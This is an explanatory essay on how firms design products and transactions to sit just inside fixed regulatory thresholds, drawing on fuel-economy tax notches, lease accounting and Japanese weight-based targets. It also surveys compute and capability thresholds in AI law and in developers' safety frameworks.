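# How regulated firms design products to sit just inside fixed regulatory thresholds, and whether AI thresholds invite the same

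## Fixed thresholds and the ways firms stay on the right side of them

A regulatory threshold is a fixed value of a measured quantity at which legal duties, taxes or permissions change. Governments have set thresholds for the grams of pollutant a car may emit in a test, for lease payments as a percentage of an asset's value, and more recently for the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A firm receives lighter treatment on one side of the threshold, which can be above it, as with fuel economy, or below it, as with emissions. The firm gains by reaching that side whether or not doing so reduces the harm that prompted the rule.

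The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which the economists Sallee and Slemrod studied in *Car Notches* (2010), is a charge on new cars with poor fuel economy that rises in steps. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon (mpg) and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4 mpg. Economists call it a notch when a tiny change in the measured quantity causes a jump like this one, of $900 a car. Between notches, better fuel economy doesn't reduce the tax, so the manufacturer of the 14.5-mpg car saves nothing more until the rating reaches 15.5.

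### Harm, quantity and test

The Gas Guzzler Tax addresses the harm that burning fuel does to people other than the driver. Inspectors cannot measure that harm for each car, so the law uses miles per gallon as a proxy, measured by a test that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes. The manufacturer runs the car on a dynamometer, which is roughly a treadmill for cars, through one set course for city driving and another for the highway. Equipment captures the exhaust, and the amount of fuel burned is calculated from the gases in it. The tax rating is an average of the two results.

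A test can mismeasure the quantity a rule regulates, and that quantity can be a poor guide to the harm. Even with a perfect test, the gas-guzzler tax would not track how much fuel a vehicle burns. A 14-mpg sports car driven only on Sundays burns less fuel in a year than a 25-mpg saloon with a long commute, yet only the sports car is taxed. Pickup trucks, sport-utility vehicles and vans are exempt however much they burn, because Congress excluded light trucks with farmers and tradespeople in mind.

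Drivers also consistently reported lower fuel economy on the road than in the official test results, a gap known as the "in-use shortfall". From 1986 the EPA multiplied the city result by 0.9 and the highway result by 0.78 for the window label, so a car that got 30 mpg in the highway test had a labeled highway figure of 23 mpg. A fixed factor corrects for the average shortfall but not for differences between models, some of which do slightly worse on the road than in the laboratory and others far worse.

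Thresholds in accounting and AI also involve a harm, a quantity and a test. With leases, the harm is an investor misjudging how much a company owes, the quantity is the lease payments as a share of the asset's value, and the test is a calculation that depends on an interest rate and a valuation. With AI, the harm might be a model helping someone build a weapon, the quantity might be the number of training operations or some level of dangerous ability, and the test is a count or an evaluation. In all three fields, the regulated firm usually carries out the test itself.

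### Five responses

A firm near a threshold can respond in five ways, which differ in how much they reduce the harm along with the regulated measurement.

The simplest way for a firm to stay on the right side of a threshold is to actually improve the product. A carmaker can design a lighter body and a more efficient engine, so that the car burns less fuel wherever anyone drives it. Such changes take years, and Sallee and Slemrod point out that manufacturers settle them long before the official test, when nobody yet knows which side of a threshold the car will land on.

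Manufacturers make small adjustments later, once they have preliminary results. A manufacturer whose car scores 14.4 mpg switches to a low-friction lubricant or adds a spoiler, and gets 14.5. The car burns slightly less fuel, but the manufacturer stops improving it once further gains bring no reward. If many manufacturers do the same, more cars end up just on the favourable side of the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain, a pattern economists call bunching.

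Structuring changes the form of a transaction but not its economic substance. Under the old US accounting rule, a company could lease an aircraft on terms that brought the payments to 89 percent of the aircraft's value, because at 90 percent the debt would have gone on the company's balance sheet. Product designers can do the same. Sallee and Slemrod recount that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. Indonesia's lighter tax on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers.

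Test optimisation means improving a product's official test result more than its performance in ordinary use. The nearest example among American cars is the "skip shift", a device that forces a manual gearbox from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe manufacturers fit it to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax. Other firms sell kits that they say disable the device, and a car with it disabled differs from the one that was tested.

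The last way is to detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised the laboratory procedure and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Regulators use the term "defeat device" for a part or program that weakens the controls in ordinary driving.

### What the law allows, and why people disagree about it

| Response | What happens to the harm | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
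| Real improvement | Falls along with the measured quantity | Lawful |
| Small adjustment | Falls slightly | Lawful |
| Structuring | Changes little or not at all | Usually lawful in form, open to challenge on substance |
| Test optimisation | Falls by less than the test result does | Lawful where the test procedure leaves room for it |
| Detecting the test | Stays high in ordinary use | Unlawful where the law bans defeat devices, and often fraud |

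Most disputes start because a firm can satisfy the wording of a rule without satisfying its aim. Legal scholars call such conduct "avoision", a blend of avoidance (lawful) and evasion (unlawful). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent and saves the firm money. One of its examples is a small 2001 Chrysler, which the company designed to count as a light truck under US environmental rules and so escape the stricter requirements for passenger cars. Whether that is compliance or a dodge depends on whether the definition is read by its words or by its purpose, and the statute often does not settle which reading is right. Courts and tax authorities add to the uncertainty because in many countries they can disregard an arrangement that has no purpose beyond satisfying the wording,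 and they may do so years after the firm has acted.

Firms have a financial incentive to avoid regulatory duties while keeping to the letter of the law. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, can cost as much as €400,000 for a single system. Fines under the Act run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue.

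Optimising a car for a test and cheating on the test can involve similar engineering. A manufacturer can raise a fuel economy rating by reprogramming a car to run in a different gear at certain speeds, and a defeat device is also software. It helps to ask whether the car behaves the same way outside the test. A car with a skip-shift gearbox does, at least until its owner disables the device, but Volkswagen's cars did not. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a manufacturer may tune an engine for exactly the speeds and temperatures in the test procedure, without software that detects the test, and still sell a car that pollutes much more outside that range.

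Whether a response is legal is also a poor guide to how much it damages the rule. A Chilean family that bought the panel truck with windows and seats paid the truck tax on what was in effect a car. Nobody lied, but this undermined the tax almost as much as lying would have.

### Why regulators use fixed numbers at all

The alternative to a numerical threshold is a principle, which states an aim and leaves someone to judge each case. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, whereas a limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright line, a threshold that decides the outcome by itself. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compared the costs of rules, such as speed limits, with those of principles, which lawyers usually call "standards". Rules typically cost more to create, but principles cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the judges who later assess what they did.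 Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply work out what it requires of them.

That predictability is very useful to a firm designing a product. An engineer can know, before the factory tools up, whether the tax on a car with a given rating will be $4,500 or $5,400. Fixed numbers also make enforcement easy, because an inspector only has to compare two numbers, not judge what a reasonable carmaker would have done. Two cars with the same rating incur the same tax, regardless of who made them or which official handles the file. Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) argues that rules also have a political advantage, because they let people who disagree on much else agree on what the law is.

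Accounting regulators have weighed these advantages against the costs. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, to study whether accounting standards should rest on principles. In their 2003 study, the staff wrote that percentage tests allow financial engineers to "achieve technical compliance with the standard while evading the intent". They also criticized principles without detail, because companies apply them differently, so investors can no longer compare the accounts, and because auditors and managers have so little guidance that enforcement becomes difficult. The staff recommended that each standard state its objective, give enough detail for consistent use, and avoid percentage tests.

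Regulators can sometimes avoid a sudden jump at a threshold by making an obligation increase gradually. A tax that rose smoothly with fuel consumption, for example, would have no notches. The case for steps, as Sallee and Slemrod present it, is that they are simple to administer and easy to notice. Many duties cannot be increased gradually, though. A company either has to publish a safety report or it does not, so a law that requires reports from only some companies has to set a threshold.

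### Thresholds for AI

AI laws and company policies use different kinds of threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three by what each measures. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^25. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very indirect measure of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warned in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold may miss a small model with harmful abilities and catch a large one with only benign abilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. It measures potential harm more directly,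 but doesn't account for who will use the model or how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for that kind of limit, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds chiefly to help set the capability thresholds.

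Legislators set the compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model above 10^25 training operations and gives its provider extra duties. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10^26 and, as the law firm Freshfields explains, aims its main obligations at developers with annual revenue over $500 million. Developers set the capability thresholds themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks were voluntary at first. California now requires large developers to publish one, but developers still choose their own thresholds, and their choices differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues,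 2026) found that OpenAI's policy had two levels for cyberattack ability, Google DeepMind's had one, and Anthropic's had none. Capability thresholds are also not defined by a number. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the higher of its two levels, based on test results and expert assessments together. Risk thresholds mostly remain unwritten. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. A review of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave OpenAI only partial credit on risk thresholds. The company had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to that definition.

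## What economic and legal theory predicts about firms near a threshold

A car that scores 14.4 mpg in the official test costs its manufacturer $900 more in Gas Guzzler Tax than one that scores 14.5. The manufacturer can pay for a change that raises the rating by 0.1 mpg, or pay the extra $900 on every car it sells. Economists predict that it will choose the cheaper option.

### The notch model

Part of the cost of a change is fixed, because the manufacturer pays for engineering time and new tests once, however many cars it sells. Call this F. The rest, c, recurs with every car, like the price of a better lubricant. A manufacturer that expects to sell N cars gains from crossing the threshold when

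900 × N > F + c × N

Carmakers say little about what such changes cost, so these figures are invented. If F is $500,000 and c is $50, each car sold contributes $850 towards the fixed cost, and the manufacturer breaks even at about 590 cars.

| Cars sold | Tax saved | Cost of the change | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $180,000 | $510,000 | Stay at 14.4 mpg |
| 600 | $540,000 | $530,000 | Cross, barely |
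| 5,000 | $4,500,000 | $750,000 | Cross |

Sales volume matters a good deal for this tax, which falls mostly on expensive, fast cars that sell in small numbers. According to Sallee and Slemrod, it applied to 77 of the 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission on the market in 2008.

The manufacturer's gain may be more or less than $900 a car. The tax is listed separately on the sticker, so avoiding it may bring in extra sales, but buyers of very expensive cars may not care about a few hundred dollars. A threshold can also matter with no tax attached. American window labels give fuel economy in whole numbers, so a highway figure of 29.49 mpg appears as 29 and one of 29.50 appears as 30. If buyers go by the label, the manufacturer has a reason to raise 29.49 to 29.50.

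The reduction in tax bears little relation to the fuel saved. Over 150,000 miles, a car that gets 14.4 mpg burns about 10,417 gallons and one that gets 14.5 mpg burns about 10,345. The manufacturer therefore avoids $900 in tax by saving 72 gallons, or $12.50 a gallon. Improving a car from 13.5 to 14.4 mpg would save almost 700 gallons over the same distance but would not reduce the tax.

Sallee and Slemrod measure the same mismatch as a subsidy per mile per gallon (mpg). The steps in the tax average $800 and come 1 mpg apart, so a smooth tax would reward each extra mpg with about $800. Under the stepped tax, a car that starts at a decimal of .4 and gains 0.1 mpg is rewarded at a rate of $8,000 per mpg. A car that starts at .3 and gains 0.2 receives $4,000 per mpg, and one that starts at .5 and gains 0.4 receives nothing. Manufacturers will therefore make some changes that cost up to ten times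 what the improvement is worth to society, and pass up others that would have been cheap.

### What the model predicts

If manufacturers reason this way, cars should bunch at ratings of 14.5, 15.5 and so on, with too few at 14.4 and 15.4. Some cars may overshoot, because a new spoiler might add 0.2 mpg when the car needed only 0.1. Sallee and Slemrod use this to explain a surplus of cars at .6 as well as .5.

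Models that sell in large numbers should bunch more than rare ones, because manufacturers can spread the fixed cost over more cars. More cars should bunch at large steps in the tax than at small ones. Vehicles that don't pay the tax, such as pickup trucks or cars rated well above 22.5 mpg, should not bunch at ratings ending in .5. This last prediction is the strongest test, because a quirk of engineering or rounding would affect untaxed vehicles too. The EPA's test results allow the comparison because they cover both taxed and untaxed vehicles.

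The unfavourable side of a threshold should also have a gap. Slemrod (2013) explains why in *Buenas notches*, using examples from income tax. The US Saver's Credit gave a married couple with an income of $30,000 a credit of 50 percent on up to $2,000 of retirement savings, but only 20 percent if they earned a dollar more. A couple who saved the full $2,000 and earned $30,200 could have worked less and kept more money. Nobody in that position should earn slightly more than $30,000, even if they otherwise barely respond to taxes.

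Slemrod describes a study of income tax in Pakistan by Kleven and Waseem, who found clear bunching but also many wage earners in the range that should be empty in theory. Self-employed people responded more readily, since employees often can't cut a few hours without changing jobs. A partly filled gap is thus compatible with the model, and Kleven and Waseem used the number of people in it to estimate how many could not adjust. The fixed cost of changing a design similarly limits how readily carmakers adjust.

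Firms can also respond by inventing a product, which is harder to spot in a distribution. Many American states tax restaurant meals but not groceries, and Slemrod notes that this rewards supermarkets for adding salad bars. In 2010, Jerusalem's property tax charged a higher rate on the whole of any flat above 120 square metres, so crossing that threshold added about 1,700 shekels a year in one zone. Slemrod repeats a story that some people bought two smaller adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. A count of flats by size would not reveal this, because each half looks like an ordinary small flat.

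### When cheating is cheaper

The manufacturer can also rig the test or lie about the result. Most analysis of this choice starts from the economic approach in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). As the legal reference site FindLaw summarises it, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for possible punishment, is positive. Raising either the probability or the severity of punishment can make that benefit negative. For a firm that cares only about money, cheating is therefore profitable when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

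The manufacturer that sells 5,000 cars would save $4.5 million in tax by cheating. A $100 million fine is more than twenty times that gain, but it deters cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 4.5 percent. If the regulator catches one cheat in fifty, the expected fine is $2 million, and cheating is more profitable than paying the tax. At a 1 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $450 million, and a regulator cannot collect more than a company owns. Executives who expect to leave before anyone finds out may discount the fine further.

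In the example, though, the manufacturer could make an honest change to the car for $750,000. That is less than the expected fine of $2 million, so it should improve the car. If the honest change cost $700 a car instead of $50, the total would be $4 million and cheating would be the cheapest choice. The model therefore predicts fraud only where honest compliance is expensive and detection is unlikely.

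Regulators cannot always make up for weak detection with larger penalties. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, show that investigators with imprecise information sometimes punish firms that complied, and very high penalties can then do more harm than moderate ones. They also cite Andreoni's 1991 work on courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If such courts convict less often as penalties rise, the best penalty is below the maximum.

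Penalties do almost nothing to deter firms from lawfully structuring deals to stay under a threshold. A company that kept its aircraft lease just under the old 90 percent line broke no rule, so the penalty in Becker's calculation was zero unless a court or authority was likely to disregard the arrangement's legal form later. A regulator who wants to stop this kind of structuring has to change the rule.

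### How the working rule drifts from the official one

In the notch model, a firm alters its product to meet the rule. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, instead models firms that apply a looser rule than the official one. An accounting report puts a project in one of two classes, and the standard sets the requirements for the class the firm prefers. As Schantl and Wagenhofer describe the model, an entrepreneur who lacks capital reports on the project's profitability, and investors use the report to decide how much to invest. The entrepreneur can stretch the classification at some cost.

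Suppose that the standard allows a favourable report only for projects with at least a 60 percent chance of success, and that the expected penalty grows with the distance below 60, as Schantl and Wagenhofer assume in their own version. An entrepreneur with a 59 percent project then gets the full benefit of a favourable report for a tiny expected penalty. One with a 55 percent project faces a larger expected penalty but still gains. If the penalty equals the benefit at 50 percent, entrepreneurs stop stretching the standard at that point, so companies behave as though the standard were 50.

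Dye calls this lower figure the "shadow standard". The official standard is stricter than the shadow standard whenever non-compliance has a finite cost. A regulator who wants companies to apply 60 percent in practice may have to set the official standard at something like 70. Choosing the right figure requires knowing what companies gain and what they fear, and Dye compares the standards that sophisticated regulators would set with those of regulators who know less about how firms report. Dye also works out when official standards will creep over time.

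The result assumes that everyone weighs the penalty against the gain from non-compliance. In the model's terms, an accountant who would not misclassify a project for any sum has an infinite cost of non-compliance, and for that accountant the two standards are the same. How far real companies drift therefore depends partly on professional norms that the model leaves out.

### Why no wording removes financial engineering

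Companies can also redesign a transaction to fit the existing rule, which is called financial engineering when the purpose is to make their accounts look better. In *Financial Engineering and the Arms Race Between Accounting Standard Setters and Preparers*, Dye, Glover and Sunder (2015) present a general theorem that no way of writing accounting standards can eliminate all financial engineering.

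*Paradox of Writing Clear Rules* (Sunder 2011) argues informally for the same conclusion. It assumes that managers gain from having a deal fall into one class, such as a rental, and that they choose the deal's terms, while accountants decide only how to record it. It also assumes that the terms vary almost continuously, since a lease can run a month longer or cost a little less, while the rule sorts leases into two or three classes. Some nearly identical leases must therefore fall into different classes. A manager whose lease falls just outside the preferred class can change the terms by a percentage point to bring it inside, with almost the same economic result.

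Moving the boundary from 90 to 80 percent does not help, because nearly identical leases fall on either side of 80 as well. Adding criteria makes the manager's task harder, but the manager can also adjust the terms they cover or introduce new ones that the rule does not mention. The argument fails only if every deal gets the same treatment, managers stop caring how their deals are classified, or even a small change in terms costs more than the better classification is worth.

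Sunder and Olson (2019), in *No Contest*, compared ten ways for a company to borrow the same amount of money, all designed to have the same net economic effect. The ten produced markedly different accounts, which illustrates how much room managers have to shape what they report.

A principle also creates a boundary, because an auditor who applies it must still decide whether a lease goes on the balance sheet. Managers just can't see exactly where that boundary lies. Sunder's paradox is that each time regulators clarify the boundary to help honest companies comply, they also show others more precisely how to evade it. Sunder argues that accounting should depend less on written rules and more on general acceptance and social norms.

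The theorem implies that some financial engineering will survive under any wording of a standard, but the amount may still vary enormously. Dye and colleagues discuss choosing standards according to how much of it they induce, and recommend ways of writing standards to reduce it. The theorem also doesn't show that wording is the main cause. Dye and colleagues give a role to managers' pay incentives, thin disclosure, transactions that are difficult to audit, the courts and culture. They also use the history of lease accounting to argue that companies respond faster than the boards that write the standards.

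How much of this carries over to physical products depends on how much time and money small changes take. Lawyers can redraft a lease in an afternoon, but a carmaker has to buy parts and test them again.

### The case for fixed lines

Kaplow's comparison of costs gives regulators a reason to use fixed lines even when firms exploit them. Most of the cost of a rule comes from writing it, while a principle has to be interpreted each time it is applied, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often people do what it governs. Millions of drivers choose a speed every day, so a speed limit is well worth working out in advance.

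Critics reply that rules are both overinclusive (they catch harmless conduct) and underinclusive (they miss harmful conduct). Kaplow answers that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. A speed limit that varies with the weather and vehicle type is still a rule, because drivers can know it before they set off. If a rule is too crude, the regulator can make it more detailed instead of replacing it with a principle.

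Schantl and Wagenhofer's model illustrates the tradeoff between a fixed threshold and a principle. Every project needs an investment of 1. Riskier projects pay 2 if they succeed, so they are worth funding when their chance of success is above 50 percent. Safer projects pay only 1.5 and need a chance above 67 percent. A single threshold at 60 percent would deny a favourable report to some good riskier projects and grant one to some bad safer projects. A principle could allow the right threshold for each type, but an investigator would first have to find out which type a company had. Each investigation would cost more, so a fixed budget would pay for less enforcement and deter fewer companies.

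In the model, whether a rule or a principle is better depends on the penalties. If penalties are low, a principle is unworkable. At somewhat higher levels a rule can still be preferable because it deters more, and at high levels a principle is better because it directs money to better projects. The same accounting standard can therefore work in a country with strong enforcement and do damage in a country without it. Using a different model, summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* (2016), Gao, Sapra and Xue favour principles where the evidence is good and the auditor is hard to compromise, and rules where the evidence is weak.

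These arguments support clear rules in general, but a tax can be clear without having steps. The economists Blinder and Rosen defended the steps themselves in 1985. Suppose a government wants households to buy more insulation, and one household would buy 10 rolls without help and 12 with a subsidy of $1 a roll. The subsidy costs $12, most of it for rolls the household would have bought anyway. If the government instead offers a single payment of $5 to anyone who buys 12, it may get the same two extra rolls for less than half the money. Blinder and Rosen showed in simulations that a single notch, such as this payment, can beat a uniform subsidy when people's tastes differ and the government can't use a more finely graded schedule.

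Sallee and Slemrod accept the logic but doubt that it explains many real notches, which they think are mostly rough approximations of a smooth schedule. They estimate the cost of the steps in the Gas Guzzler Tax, assuming that an extra mpg is worth $800 to society and that manufacturers had already made every change worth making without the tax. By their estimate, late adjustments to reach the next step produced a net loss of $10.50 for each car in the taxed range, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70. If this is roughly right, the steps are justified only if being simple to administer and easy to notice is worth more than about $13 a car.

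### Goodhart's law as a testable claim

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This version is hard to test because it leaves out how much worse the measure gets and for which products.

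A more precise version compares how much the harm falls, before and after the rule, for a given improvement in the measured quantity. Suppose that before the rule, cars with 10 percent lower emissions in the laboratory also had 10 percent lower emissions on the road. Goodhart's law predicts a weaker relationship among cars that manufacturers altered because of the rule. If those cars emit 50 percent less in the laboratory but only 10 percent less on the road, each percentage point of improvement in the laboratory now reduces road emissions by a fifth as much as before. The relationship should not weaken in this way among similar products that the rule doesn't cover.

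Bunching alone does not confirm Goodhart's law. The manufacturer that reaches 14.5 mpg with a better lubricant has responded to the threshold, and perhaps wasted money, but its car burns 72 gallons less, and the rating is still as good a guide to fuel use as before. Testing Goodhart's law requires measuring the harm separately from the official test, which for diesel cars means comparing emissions in the laboratory with emissions on the road. If both fall together as the legal limit tightens, Goodhart's law is wrong about diesel cars.

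## Statistical evidence: products and accounts that cluster at the threshold

Economists look for a response to a threshold by comparing the distribution of products that firms sell with an estimate of what it would be without the threshold. If more products sit just on the favourable side than the estimate predicts, firms have probably responded. Economists call this a bunching study, and its reliability depends on the estimate, because nobody can observe what firms would have sold without the threshold.

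### American cars just above the tax line

The Gas Guzzler Tax falls in steps, or notches, at fuel-economy ratings ending in .5, so a car rated 14.5 mpg is taxed less than one rated 14.4. The higher rating is no easier to engineer, so without the tax, a model near a notch should be about as likely to have a rating ending in .4 as in .5. Sallee and Slemrod examined the tax records of 1,221 models taxed between 1991 and 2009 and found 249 with ratings ending in one of those two digits. Of these, 150 ended in .5 and 99 in .4. If manufacturers had ignored the notches, a count of 150 or more would occur by chance only about seven times in 10,000 (p = 0.0007).

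The even split could be slightly wrong. More cars get 20 mpg than 13, so ratings ending in .5 should slightly outnumber those ending in .4 anyway. To predict the split, Sallee and Slemrod fitted a straight line and a more flexible curve to the counts at all the other ratings. The line raised the expected number of .5 ratings from 124.5 to 125.4, and the curve raised it to 124.8, so the slope explains almost none of the excess.

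Car models that sell well bunch more at the notches, as the notch model predicts when part of the cost of changing a car is fixed. Among cars within 0.2 mpg of a notch, a model with ten times the sales of another was about 10 percentage points more likely to be on the favourable side. A lower tax also raises sales by lowering the price, but buyers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price for that to explain the difference. At three of the ten notches, cars with ratings ending in .5 did not outnumber those ending in .4, which also fits the pattern because the cars there were luxury models with very low fuel economy that sold in small numbers.

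The evidence was weaker for the prediction that larger tax steps produce more bunching. Among cars that paid the tax, the size of the step made no detectable difference. A relationship appears only when the data include cars around 22.5 mpg, where the tax begins. Of the models within 1 mpg of that line, 82 percent were above it, compared with a predicted 57 percent. Crossing the line saves $1,000 in tax, but it also avoids the official "gas guzzler" label, and the data don't show how much each motive mattered.

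The strongest support comes from vehicles whose makers had no tax to avoid. Sallee and Slemrod calculated the same rating for 5,422 cars too efficient to be taxed and 3,236 light trucks that were in the taxed range but exempt. Neither group clustered at .5, which rules out a quirk of rounding or engineering.

In 1985, as the tax began to reach cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg, the share of cars in that range dropped sharply and the share of light trucks jumped. Sallee interprets this as carmakers designing vehicles to count as trucks. The excess at .5 does not include these vehicles, so it may miss the larger response.

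Car models also bunched just above the points where the fuel economy on window labels rounds up. This bunching was strongest among the three big American carmakers, which sell more of their cars in the United States and had long experience adjusting their fleets to meet fuel-economy rules.

| Rating | Models ending in .4 or .5 | On the favourable side | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Guzzler Tax | 249 | 150 | 124.5 |
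| Highway label, all makers | 1,424 | 791 | 712 |
| City label, all makers | 1,382 | 742 | 691 |
| Highway label, big three | 492 | 290 | 246 |
| City label, big three | 464 | 296 | 232 |

### A surprise in Canada

In March 2007 the Canadian government announced rebates of up to $2,000 for efficient vehicles and taxes of up to $4,000 on inefficient ones, both set in steps. Carmakers said the scheme took them by surprise. They had already designed and rated their 2007 models but still had some months to alter the 2008 ones.

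Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Only 46 moved to a different step, 41 of them to a better one. Ordinary technical progress would also move cars to better steps, so the 71 models that started within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better step are more informative. Manufacturers changed the fuel consumption of 56 of them. Of those, 26 reached the better step by a margin of 0.2 litres or less, and only 3 missed it by 0.2 litres or less. About 28 percent of the models that started close to a step improved by 0.3 litres or more, compared with 14 percent of the rest.

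A few months is too short to design a new engine but long enough for smaller changes. Engineers can use better lubricants, add spoilers or side skirts, substitute lighter parts, change the tyres, or fit panels under the car to smooth the airflow. A manufacturer can also try to raise the rating without altering any car. It could repeat the test and hope for a lucky result, but American rules require it to report every valid test and average the results. It could build more of a model's lighter version, since versions with the same engine and transmission share a rating, but that is expensive. Carmakers rarely discuss any of this, though Nissan said in 2009 that it would adjust certain models to qualify for the American "cash for clunkers" subsidy.

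### What the late changes cost

Bunching counts also allow an estimate of waste. Among all models that paid the Gas Guzzler Tax from 1980 to 2009, ratings ending in .3 and .4 made up 16 percent, where an even spread would give 20. Roughly 4 percent of models therefore seem to have moved. Sallee and Slemrod calculate the social gain per taxed car as

(e − τ/2) × ΔX

Here e is the assumed value to society of an extra mpg, again $800. τ is the tax saving per mpg among the cars that moved, which averages $4,766. ΔX is the fuel economy gained, averaged over all taxed cars, which is about 0.0066 mpg. The formula halves τ because the changes range in cost from almost nothing to nearly as much as the tax they save.

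Their case against steps rests on a net loss of about $10.50 a car. Changes that were worth making gained 48 cents a car, while changes that cost more than they were worth lost $10.98. The late changes would have paid off overall only if an extra mpg were worth more than $2,383 to society, about three times the assumed value. The calculation leaves out any savings from engines and bodies that manufacturers designed years earlier with the tax in mind, so it can be used to judge the steps but not the tax itself.

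### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a reason to make a car worse by adding weight, whereas an American carmaker near a notch usually makes the car slightly better. The Japanese targets fell in steps as weight rose. Under the standard for 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car weighing 1,510 kilograms and 10.5 for one weighing 1,520. A company had to meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets, so adding ten kilograms to one popular model could ease the whole company's obligation.

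In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined government data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They grouped the models by weight into 10-kilogram bins and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the notches. The curve gives the expected number of models at each notch, and any models above that number are the excess.

This slightly overstates the excess, because the extra models at a notch would otherwise have been at other weights. Ito and Sallee assumed they came from the step just below, so they put them back there, refitted the curve and repeated the process until the estimates stopped changing. Where the models appear to have come from also gives an estimate of how much weight each one gained.

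Between 2001 and 2008, the bin at 1,520 kilograms held 285 more models than expected, or 3.75 times the expected number. Those extra models had gained about 115 kilograms on average. At 2,020 kilograms, the count was 8.5 times the expected number. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10 percent of all models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, or around a tenth of a car's weight. The true gain may be larger, because they assume no model moved up more than one step.

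In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps in different places. Ito's *What is the Optimum Policy Design for Fuel Economy Compliance?* points out that the clusters moved to the new thresholds. This suggests that carmakers were responding to the schedule, since a technical reason for building cars of exactly 1,520 kilograms would still have applied after the schedule changed.

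Carmakers added weight where it gave them an easier fuel-economy target. From 2009, buyers received about $1,000 for choosing a model that beat the target for its weight, and Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012 to see how manufacturers made them eligible. Most ordinary cars that qualified had gained both fuel economy and weight. Kei-cars, a Japanese class with tiny engines, are so light that their targets barely changed with weight, and most of those that qualified had improved their fuel economy and become slightly lighter.

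Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of the danger only. They used an estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) raises a car's lifetime chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points, and valued a life at $9.3 million. An extra 110 kilograms then costs about $2,000 per affected car. If a tenth of the 5 million cars sold in Japan each year gain that weight, the total is $1.0 billion a year, or about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

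This figure is much rougher than the bunching estimate. An earlier draft by Ito and Sallee put the annual cost at $686 million. They also counted models rather than sales, so the total could be far off if the models that gained weight sold unusually well or badly. There is some evidence that they sold well. *Unintended Consequences of Japan's EcoCar Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) used sales data from 2005 to 2021 and found that models adjusted to pass a weight threshold gained 31 percent in relative market share.

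Okajima and colleagues also estimate that the practice added 133,162 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the period, or only about 8,000 tonnes a year. This estimate depends on a model in which the heavier cars gained about 103,000 sales while other compliant cars lost fewer than 4,000. If more of the heavier cars' buyers would have bought another car anyway, the increase was smaller.

The rationale for weight-based targets is that they spread improvements somewhat more evenly across cars, which lowers the cost to society. A single target of 20 kilometres per litre requires only a small improvement from a car that already manages 19 and a large one from a car that manages 10, and it would be cheaper if both improved by a moderate amount. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that Ito and Sallee's published results show the weight-based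 system to be cheaper than a single target without trading, but twice as costly as a single target with credits that companies can trade. Trading lets a maker of heavy cars pay a maker of light ones to improve instead, and no maker gains by adding weight because the target is the same for every car.

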